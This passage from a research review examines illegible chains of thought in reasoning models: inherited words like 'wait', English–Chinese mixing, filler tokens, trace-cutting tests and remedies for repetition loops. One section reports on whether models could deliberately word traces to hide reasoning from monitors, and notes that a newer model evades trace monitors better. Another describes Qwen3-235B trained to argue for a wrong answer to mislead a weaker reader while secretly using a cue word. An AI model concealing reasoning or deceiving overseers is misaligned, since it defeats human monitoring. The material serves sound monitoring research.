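| Reinforcement learning directly from a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The models in the first row gained a median of 42.9 percentage points in mathematics accuracy, and all but one did so without taking up the word "wait". The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, partly because its base model does badly with the prompt template used. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace "wait". The one model that took up the word was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base and came to write it about once every 3,400 tokens. Kou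 and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in that base model, whose pretraining included a lot of synthetic and reasoning data.

OLMo-3's developers released the model from every training stage, so its use of "wait" can be tracked through training. The rate rose about a hundredfold before any reinforcement learning, from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces.

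Reinforcement learning can then make a model use an inherited word more often. In the released version of OLMo-3 trained directly from the base model with outcome rewards, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. The word also became a better signal of an error. Kou and colleagues had the model continue from correct working and from a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. During training, the rate rose from 47.1 to 73.7 per cent after an error and from 19.9 to 25.4 per cent after correct working. So a borrowed word can become more closely connected to the reasoning, although the model also raised more false alarms.

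In a different setting, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait", which brought the word's rate to 7.52. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't occur once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. The word also disappeared when the team raised the length limit. This matters because almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and received no reward, so training might just have been shortening them. This model had learned to write "wait" from the traces and didn't need it.

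The study compares released models that differ in many ways besides their exposure to "wait", and its reinforcement-learning runs use models of up to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero's 671 billion. It also counts uses of "wait", but a model can recheck its work without writing the word. The mid-training traces from which OLMo-3 learned the word presumably came from earlier models, so the study is more direct evidence that models inherit the word from other models than that they borrow it from people.

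The history of "wait" shows that a word can become many times more common during reinforcement learning without having originated there. Because "wait" is ordinary English, its history doesn't explain where "marinade" came from. The words that Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked in o3 also grew more common during reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't check whether they were already used the same way in o3's earlier training data.

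### Mixing English and Chinese

Language mixing looks like a better case for an efficient code, because a bilingual model could choose whichever language expresses an idea more briefly or precisely. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, give an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model writes the English word "undefined", which is one token. The two usual Chinese expressions take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Switching languages does shorten the text here, but it does so with an existing human word that any bilingual reader understands.

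Other switches have more to do with habit. The model uses English for technical terms like "Cauchy" and for set phrases like "Final Answer", perhaps because its training examples did. When it gets stuck, it sometimes changes language completely, but often still fails to solve the problem.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, looked for similar patterns in about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. Models often quoted part of the question in its original language or translated it into a language they handle better, usually English and sometimes Chinese. People do much the same when they reason in a second language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages most often when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and that they mixed more on harder tasks.

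Studies differ on whether traces that mix languages more densely do better, as we would expect if mixing were the beginning of a better language. Lin and Jurgens found no significant benefit from frequent switching in these traces, after allowing for differences between models, languages and questions. In a larger set of over 80,000 traces, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, and accurate use of foreign words with right ones. By contrast, *x1* (2026) reports slightly larger gains on questions where its model mixed languages more. These are all correlations, so they don't show whether the mixing affected the answers.

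Outcome-reward training seems to increase language mixing in some models. Li and colleagues gave several Qwen models mathematics problems in Chinese. The base model mixed languages on 14.8 per cent of them, the ordinary chat model on 8.8 per cent, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview on 77.4 per cent. They also tracked a much smaller model during reinforcement learning and found that it mixed languages more as training went on. Among its attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages tended to score better, so the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforced them. Li and colleagues call their conclusion about training preliminary because the released models differ in other ways too.

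R1-Zero is known for mixing languages, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to a base model trained mostly on English and Chinese. But in tests by Li and colleagues, it mixed languages on only 10.9 per cent of the Chinese problems, compared with 27.1 per cent for R1, which DeepSeek had trained to mix less. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. They also accessed both models through OpenRouter, where the choice of host can change the output considerably.

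### Does a cost show that mixing helps?

The reward that DeepSeek-AI used to keep R1's traces in one language has a simple formula:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

Under this reward, a 1,000-word trace in which 100 words are Chinese and the rest English scores 0.9, and replacing the Chinese words with English would raise the score to 1.0. Performance fell slightly with the reward, and people often cite that drop as evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason.

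The evidence comes from a small experiment in which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model than R1, with and without a reward for consistent language. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent. With it, the language stayed consistent, performance in mathematics was comparable, and performance in coding was slightly worse. 1a3orn points out that a model that had copied a bilingual person's working word for word would show the same kind of loss, so we can't use the loss to tell whether the model invented a code or borrowed human notes.

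Li and colleagues tested language mixing more directly by blocking it. When QwQ-32B-Preview was answering in Chinese, they prevented it from producing English words but still allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They conclude that mixing is a deliberate strategy that improves reasoning.

Accuracy might fall for at least two other reasons. First, the model may reason better in English. When the question was in English, it switched to Chinese on only 0.6 per cent of problems, yet its accuracy was about the same for questions in either language. Nearly pure English reasoning therefore did as well as mixed reasoning, so the mixing may have helped only because it let the model use its stronger language.

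Results on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination support this explanation, since the model did better on them when restricted to Chinese than when free to mix languages. It had presumably seen many such questions in Chinese, so English was the weaker choice. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other studies. Making a model reason in the language of the question reduces accuracy on reasoning tasks, most of all in languages with little training data, but can help with questions about a particular culture.

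Second, blocking tokens is a crude intervention. If the model is about to write "undefined", the best Chinese alternative may be one with a very low probability, and all the later reasoning has to build on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may itself reduce performance. DeepSeek's reward is gentler because the model can learn during training to reason well in one language, and its performance in mathematics hardly changed. The experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from imposing the constraint suddenly.

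Some language mixing appears to help. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a particular switch would lead to a right answer. They blocked only the switches predicted to be harmful and forced some predicted to be helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the entrance-exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between test splits. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does not block any switches.

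It describes models trained on traces written mainly in English, with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. In most cases they did better than models trained on traces in only one of the two languages. Keeping the question's own terms is useful, but a bilingual person would do the same, and anyone who knows both languages can still read the trace.

### Could the odd wording be deliberate concealment?

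A model might also write strangely to hide its reasoning from a monitor. To do that on purpose, it would need some control over the wording of its traces. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had very little. It gave 13 reasoning models standard test questions and an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Control also declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In the version of OLMo-3 whose use of "wait" multiplied, control fell more than tenfold during training.

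These results make it unlikely that a model like o3 was choosing its strange words to hide something. They don't rule out concealment that training has built in, because a model can acquire a habit through rewards without being able to adopt it on request.

The March result no longer holds for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When asked to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, GPT-5.5 failed to comply and wrote clipped notes like "Need follow weird instruction", while GPT-6 Astra wrote the whole calculation in alternating letters. When asked to think about anything except the question, GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still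 answered correctly.

That question asked for an official's nickname, which a model can answer from memory, so the example is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra shows no sign of hiding its real reasoning in unrelated text. The OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading trace monitors in some tests. Deliberate concealment is therefore a more serious possibility for the latest models than it was for o3, but a model that can control its wording this well has little need for gibberish, which would draw attention to the trace.

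## Does the model need the unreadable text to reach its answer?

Text that a model copied from human notes or picked up by accident can still help it reach an answer. It could help in at least four ways, and people who disagree about whether gibberish is functional often have different ones in mind.

### Four kinds of help

The unreadable text may contain information that the model uses. R1's garbled chemistry trace contains "answer a 2", and the model may have taken its final answer, 2, from there. A private code would help in the same way, as long as the model could decode it.

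The tokens may provide computation whatever they say, so a row of dots might help as much as a row of words.

A model may do worse without the text even if the text does nothing except keep the context familiar. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to answer two mathematics questions in one response, and penalised it for mentioning anything relevant to the second question in its trace for the first. The model got 96.5 per cent of the second questions right. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4 per cent, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored the original accuracy, so the drop didn't depend on what the trace said.

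Nonsense may also help a model abandon an approach that isn't working. Duan and colleagues found that attention is high for the last few lines of a trace, so a burst of unrelated words could push a failing argument out of those lines and make a new approach more likely. If so, almost any unrelated text would have the same effect.

To tell these apart, a researcher could alter the nonsense, have the model continue from there, and see whether its accuracy changes. Ideally the results would look like this:

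| How the nonsense helps | Replace it with dots | Replace it with nonsense from another trace | Delete it and retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | worse | worse | worse |
| Computation | same | same | worse |
| Familiar context | worse | same | same |
| Reset | same, if dots also interrupt the old argument | same | same, if the model learns to change course without it |

Real results would be messier, because dots can disrupt a model that has never seen them in a trace, and one passage can help in several ways. But a single test can't settle the question. Deleting the nonsense is the easiest test, but it could lower accuracy in all four cases.

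Whether familiarity should count is also debatable. Fabien Roger, a researcher who commented on Jose's post, thinks it shouldn't, because the model would do just as well if it had never got used to the text.

### Cutting QwQ's traces where they become illegible

The main evidence that models use illegible text comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose cut off each QwQ trace at the point where GPT-4o graded it 6 or higher for illegibility. He gave the legible opening to another copy of QwQ and closed the reasoning section, so the copy had to answer immediately. If all the useful reasoning were in the legible part, the answers should have been almost as good as before.

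Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, according to the abstract of Jose's paper, and incorrect answers increased by 36 per cent, according to his post. These figures appear to describe the same experiment. They can differ because an answer can drop from correct to only partially correct.

Both figures are probably relative changes. For correct answers to fall by 53 percentage points, QwQ would have had to get more than half of the answers fully right at first, on questions where R1, a much larger model, got about 40 per cent. If 40 out of 100 answers were correct, 20 partially correct and 40 incorrect, a 53 per cent fall in correct answers would leave about 19, and a 36 per cent rise in incorrect answers would bring them to about 54. The remaining 27 would be partially correct.

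The main objection is that the cut removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any readable reasoning. One commenter imagined a trace that reasons sensibly, lapses into "marinade", and then reasons sensibly again. Cutting it at the first "marinade" would lower accuracy even if the nonsense did nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000, in case the large chunks had removed important readable text, and got similar results. Smaller chunks make the cut more precise, but it still removes any readable text that comes later.

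The model also hadn't finished thinking when Jose cut its trace. When he let it continue from the cut, it very often wrote at least as much reasoning again, so he demanded an immediate answer. A model that has to stop halfway through a hard chemistry problem will usually do worse, even if its trace is readable. A useful control would cut readable traces at the same depth and demand an immediate answer. If accuracy fell as much, stopping early would be enough to explain the drop.

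*What counts as illegible reasoning?* found that GPT-4o also marked QwQ down for writing in Chinese, so some of the text that Jose removed was probably coherent reasoning in Chinese rather than gibberish. It would not be surprising if that reasoning was useful to the model.

The commenter suggested having a capable model delete only the nonsensical words from the trace, and predicted little loss of accuracy. Jose agreed that something like this was going on, but doubted that a model could pick out the right words. When he asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, it only reported being confused. He expected even a good editor to remove something useful from traces as garbled as o3's.

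Deleting gibberish from a chain of thought could lower a model's accuracy even if the gibberish was useless, because the edited text would be unfamiliar to the model. Roger's 2025 post *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a loss from a change of format alone in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to put its thoughts into separate marked blocks, with no change to the wording, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7 per cent. A loss of that size after deleting gibberish would therefore be hard to interpret.

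### Do illegible traces end in better answers?

Jose's second test used unedited traces. He had QwQ answer each question 100 times and checked whether the more legible traces ended in right answers more often. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce both less legible traces and more mistakes. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in correctness.

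Some questions showed a positive correlation and others a negative one. With 100 attempts, two unrelated quantities will typically show a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction by chance, so the mixed signs needn't mean that gibberish helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Jose concludes that illegible reasoning is not generally more effective than plain language, but the noisy scores weaken the test. If the scores mostly reflect Chinese text and indecision, they would obscure much of any effect, helpful or harmful, that real gibberish had.

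Also, the correlation compares illegible reasoning with legible reasoning, while the cut compares illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, so the two results don't conflict. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish R1 produced when hosted by Targon did no better than stopping early, but didn't test this.

Another commenter on Jose's post gave QwQ complete traces, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the same question. Traces with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared once the commenter controlled for the length of the reasoning. QwQ's illegibility scores rise towards the end of a trace, so long traces tend to have higher scores, and they may also contain more finished work. The commenter gives no figures and remained curious about the cause,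 but the result shows that length can make illegible text look useful.

### Deleting the nonsense and retraining

Caleb Biddulph proposed a cleaner test, which is to collect a model's traces and answers, remove the illegible tokens, fine-tune the model on the edited traces, and compare its accuracy with the original's. In a second version, dots replace the deleted text, in case the model was using the illegible tokens for computation. Retraining gets the model used to the edited traces, so their unfamiliarity should no longer affect its accuracy. Roger suggested a similar test and was 90 per cent confident that deleting the illegible text would reduce performance by no more than 3 per cent for any model in Jose's study. Jose expected a larger loss for traces as illegible as o3's. He had wanted to run such a test but never did.

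No published study seems to have done this with traces that contain gibberish. The SPAR team that trained small models to write odd tokens suggested a similar comparison but didn't run it. Only OpenAI has enough of o3's traces to do this for that model.

The closest experiment is Roger's own, which tested whether a model stores information in the wording or layout of readable traces and uses it later. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces from the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH. Paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, gave slightly worse results.

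Roger also tried cruder changes on a weaker base model. Randomly deleting 5 per cent of the words in the traces before fine-tuning lowered performance slightly, and deleting 20 per cent lowered it much more. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased traces, so it probably came from losing ordinary words and not from damage to a hidden code. Fine-tuning the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering gave poor results, as did giving it an empty trace. Performance on these problems therefore depended on the content of the trace and not on its exact wording.

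This can't show what gibberish does, because Claude's traces were readable to begin with, but it does show how to interpret the missing experiment. If the retrained model did as well as the original, it wouldn't need the deleted text. If it did worse, the text might have been useful, or the edited traces might just be harder to imitate, as traces were when words were removed at random. Roger adds the complication that a hidden code could help a model while it is learning, even if the finished model can do without it.

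### Measuring a passage without editing it

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step in a way that avoids unfamiliar text altogether. They stop a trace at some point $s$ and have the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer estimates the value $V(s)$. Then they add the next step $a$ from the original trace and sample again, which gives $Q(s,a)$. The step's advantage is

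$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two passages that both look like ordinary self-checks. The first, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again," had no effect on its chance of reaching its eventual answer. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Fifty samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true value is 50 per cent. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting changes over many steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent confident that it moved the value by more than 10 points. Such steps were fairly rare in the small Qwen3 models they studied. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying these steps, especially when the final answer was right. There is little reason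 to expect a reader to do better when the text is unreadable.

The same method could test whether gibberish resets a stuck argument. A researcher would sample continuations from just before and just after a burst of nonsense. If the continuations from after the burst succeeded more often, that would show the burst helped. Inserting nonsense from another trace would then show whether the particular words mattered. Du and colleagues didn't study gibberish, but anyone with an open-weight model that produces it could run this test.

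The method used by Du and colleagues can't show whether the model could have answered without any reasoning, because every continuation still contains some. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to end up with the right answer from the first step in 61 per cent of responses. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. The result shows that the model didn't depend on one lucky step, but it may still have needed some reasoning text.

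### When dots and counting help

Researchers can test whether tokens can help through computation alone by using filler tokens, such as dots, which have no content. The main limitation of these tokens is that they let a transformer do more computation in parallel but don't allow a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The network has a fixed number of layers, and each position in the text passes through all of them. A layer can read what earlier positions computed, but only from the layer below. A written word allows a longer chain because it can carry a result back to the bottom layer.

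In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that small, specially trained transformers can use filler dots in place of a written chain of thought on certain tasks that split into parallel parts. Ordinary chatbots of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. Pfau and colleagues warned that this might change at larger scale, and larger models have since done better with filler.

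Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, with counting | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with counting |
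|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Filler helps some models a lot, while others gain nothing or do slightly worse. The effect also depends on the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, the types that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to nearly zero because the model switched from short answers to long ones.

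Some of the filler's benefit comes from something other than computation. On one version of the multiplication task, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading the question, so they couldn't be used to compute any of the answer, but the filler still helped. It may have changed how the network distributed its attention, or the model may have benefited from the answer's later position in the text.

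The best evidence that a model can use filler text for computation comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and required an immediate answer. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent, and from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the computation done over the filler depends on the question.

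Brauer and colleagues then examined the network's activity on questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. One number tended to appear at the early dots and the other at later ones, and their sum appeared just before the answer. To check that the model used these values, the team took two questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored activity at the dots from the first to the second. The answer to the first question then rose from 96th to 11th place on average in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

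Meaningless tokens can therefore help a model do computation that its text doesn't show, and the model can also write these tokens itself. Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7 per cent of the equation problems without filler and 39.2 per cent when it wrote 25 dots first.

But the effect doesn't extend to most tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) added between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens to questions from many benchmarks and found practically no effect overall. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding ordinary spaces, dots and dashes improved scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 percentage points, but by much less for the larger models it tested.

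Training hasn't strengthened the effect much either. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B outcome rewards for answers that followed filler. The model quickly began using certain kinds of filler more often, such as colours and fruits on the multiplication task, but neither this training nor fine-tuning produced a lasting advantage.

These experiments suggest that extra computation is a poor explanation for gibberish in a long trace. In most of them, filler helped a model that couldn't write anything else, whereas a reasoning model has already written thousands of tokens that provide computation as well as content. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, 300 tokens of nonsense make up only 3 per cent of the positions, and 300 tokens of readable text would provide just as many.

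### Training on traces that belong to other problems

Even readable traces may help for reasons unrelated to what they mean to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell $n$ with the lowest

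$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h(n)$ is the number still needed if there were no walls. Each line of a trace records a cell and these two numbers, so a program can check whether the model has carried out the search properly. This isn't possible with a page of R1's English.

Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained only on solutions, but they often reached correct solutions after invalid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze with the search trace from a different maze. Models trained on these pairs did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze they hadn't seen in training. Outcome-reward training made the solutions more accurate without consistently making the traces more valid. Trace length had little to do with how hard the maze was.

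A trace about a different maze can't contain useful information about the one the model is solving, so its content can't explain the benefit. The trace might give the model more computation, or the extra text might change what the model learns in some other way. So a model can do better with a trace than without one and still not use its content.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) collects similar results. In one experiment, Llama and Qwen models that learned question answering from incorrect traces did better than models that learned from correct ones. The paper also cites Dualformer, a model trained on A* traces with steps missing. Dualformer is weaker evidence, because such traces still contain plenty of correct information.

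It is unclear how far the maze results extend to large reasoning models. A small network may learn to find a path directly from the map, without needing the trace. But a long calculation may not fit into a fixed number of layers, in which case the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, such as the trace. Roger's counting experiment supports this, since the model did badly on mathematics when its trace had no content. The maze results are a good reason not to assume that a model uses its trace, but they don't show that it can always do without one.

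### How much does the answer depend on the trace?

The 40-task study by Yu and colleagues puts a number on this dependence. Their first score, which they call causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares the probability $p_k$ of the final answer after $k$ tokens of the trace with its value $p_T$ after all $T$:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between two distributions over whether the model gives its final answer. It is zero when the two probabilities of that answer are equal and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds about 0.69. If the final answer has a probability of 95 per cent throughout the trace, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 10 per cent for the first nine tenths of the trace and then jumps to 95 per cent, CIR is about 0.39.

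Yu and colleagues' other score is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They delete the answer from the trace, then give the trace to GPT-4o-mini both with and without the question. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

How the model used its traces before training partly predicted how it used them afterwards, with a rank correlation between starting and final values of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Outcome rewards therefore didn't usually make an idle trace useful, but training the model on examples of better traces first did. On eight tasks with idle traces, CIR ended at about 0.05 after outcome rewards alone, and at about 0.4 when the model had first learned from 64 or 512 examples. SR rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512.

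Higher accuracy didn't reliably come with greater dependence on the trace. The correlation between the gain in accuracy and the change in CIR was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. So we can't infer that a model needs its trace just because it became more accurate while writing one.

Like Jose's test, CIR stops the model early and makes it answer, so a high score could mean either that something later in the trace mattered or that the interruption confused the model. A low score is more informative, because the answer stayed the same despite the interruption. A high score also can't show which words affected the answer. CIR is an average over the whole trace, so it could be high for a trace that contains a good calculation and a page of useless gibberish.

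### Loops, token soup, shorthand and drifted words

A verbatim loop that runs to the length limit doesn't help, because the model never gives an answer. Repetition before the loop might help. *Think Fast* found that repeating the question modestly improved the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models when they couldn't write a trace. A model that restates a problem early in its trace may also benefit, since it processes the restatement after reading the whole question. There is no sign that the benefit continues for the tenth or hundredth repetition, and a model's vague statements that it will check again can contribute nothing, as in the geometry problem.

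The evidence that models need token soup is weak. Jose's cut can't separate the effect of removing the nonsense from that of removing the readable reasoning after it, and R1 did at least as well on a host that returned clean traces. The small models in the SPAR project seemed not to use their nonsense. A model could still do worse with the soup deleted because it is used to having it there, and a burst of soup might occasionally help it leave an approach that isn't working. The soup seems unlikely to be a hidden code. It is less clear whether o3 needs its runs of "disclaim" and "illusions", because outsiders can't edit its traces and OpenAI hasn't published a test that does.

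Shorthand is the kind of unreadable text most likely to carry content the model needs. A clipped line such as "Dog before cat" records a step in a puzzle that later steps may depend on. But the model probably doesn't need the line to be clipped. A full sentence would preserve the same step, and Claude's base model learned about as well from paraphrases as from the original traces. Nobody has run that comparison on traces as terse as those of DeepSeek V3.2, where full sentences would also use more of the token limit.

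Drifted words probably carry content too. "Watchers" has a grammatical role in o3's sentences and refers to something relevant to the plan, so replacing it with a random noun would change the plan's meaning. Replacing it with "graders" might change very little, at least after retraining. The special sense could still matter if the word has acquired a function that its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest. Baherwani and colleagues produced such a case by rewarding Qwen3-235B for right answers that a weaker model couldn't guess from the trace. The trained model stated the correct answer early, wrote a word like "wait" or "however", and then argued for a wrong answer. The weaker model followed the argument to the wrong answer, while the trained model used the cue word to return to its first answer. A paraphrase that dropped "wait" as padding would have removed that cue.

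## How can looping and gibberish be prevented, and what does it cost?

Loops are the easiest of these problems to treat, because a developer can step in while the model is still writing. Token soup and drifted words mostly require changes to training.

### Changing how the model picks its next token

The simplest remedy for loops is a higher temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose tokens other than the most probable one. This works well on ordinary hard questions. Duan and colleagues ran 12 open reasoning models on 30 contest problems and 200 graduate-level questions. At a temperature of 0.1, some models got stuck repeating sentences in 12 or 13 per cent of their responses, but at 1.0 none of the models did.

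The effect was less consistent on the problems the team wrote to provoke loops. In Phi-4-reasoning, the same change cut statement loops from 33 to 9 per cent, but numerical loops rose from 20 to 39 per cent. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because traces are still much longer than necessary.

Another option is to lower the scores of tokens the model has already used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for a repetition penalty. If a token with score $z$ has already appeared, its new score is

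$$z'=\begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z>0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z<0,\end{cases}$$

with $\theta$ typically between 1.1 and 1.3. Suppose the next word of a loop scores 20 and the best unused alternative scores 8. With $\theta=1.1$, the 20 drops to about 18.2, and the alternative's probability rises from 0.0006 to only about 0.004 per cent. The hundredth repetition gets the same discount as the first, so an established loop can easily carry on. Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 to every open model they tested, and many still looped.

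Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the score instead:

$$z'=z-\alpha\cdot\text{count}-\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{already used}].$$

The frequency part of the penalty, set by $\alpha$, grows with each use. At $\alpha=0.1$, it cancels the loop's lead of 12 after 120 uses. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that loops still formed under such a penalty, in Qwen3-8B as late as the 86th repetition, before the penalty grew large enough to break them. But the penalty also grows for common words. If "the" has appeared 400 times in a long trace, it loses 40 points, which practically bans it. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) notes that penalties can suppress legitimate repetition, such as names and small grammatical words, and must be retuned for each model and dataset.

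The presence part, $\beta$, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any word already used. Doubleword, which hosts Qwen3.5-397B, sets it to 1.5 by default to discourage endless repetition. Its documentation warns that higher values may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly lower performance. A likely reason for the mixing is that once a trace has used an English word, the penalty lowers that word's score but not the score of its Chinese equivalent. If stray Chinese appears in a trace, it is worth checking this setting before blaming the model's training.

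These penalties count single tokens, but a loop is a repeated sequence. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a clear example, a model with a vocabulary of only 256 bytes. Every common byte appears within a few steps, so the penalties lowered the scores of all of them together and had no effect on loops. A newer penalty called DRY lowers a token's score only if the token would continue a repeat of earlier text. In one test, Qwen3-4B generated text about 5 per cent more slowly with a variant called DRY-C than with DRY.

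A program can also stop the model when it repeats itself. The one in *x1* ends the response if the latest block of text has already appeared anywhere earlier in it. This saves computation but leaves the user without an answer, and it can also cut off a response that repeats a long expression for a good reason.

### An early warning

Duan and colleagues tried to catch statement loops before the wording repeats. Their classifier gives each sentence a score $x_i$ based on the network's hidden states, with higher scores for sentences that resemble a loop. One high score means little, because healthy traces also contain moments of doubt. The detector therefore keeps a running total, using a method called cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

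$$S_i=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{i-1}+(x_i-r)\bigr).$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal traces. Sentences that score above $r$ add to the total and those below it subtract, but the total never falls below zero, so a long run of low scores can't cancel out later high ones. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold $h$ for several sentences in a row.

For example, let $r=-2$ and $h=5$, and require three sentences in a row. The first trace below is starting to loop, while the second goes wrong only briefly.

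| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace, score | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First trace, running total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Second trace, score | −2 | 5 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Second trace, running total | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first trace triggers the alarm at the sixth sentence, even though all its scores are below the second trace's score of 5. The second trace crosses the threshold once and drops back below it.

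Requiring several sentences in a row above the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector also misses more loops. When a single sentence was enough, it caught 86 per cent of the loops in Phi-4-reasoning-plus but also flagged 58 per cent of the model's normal traces. When several were required, it caught 72 per cent of the loops and flagged 26 per cent of the normal traces.

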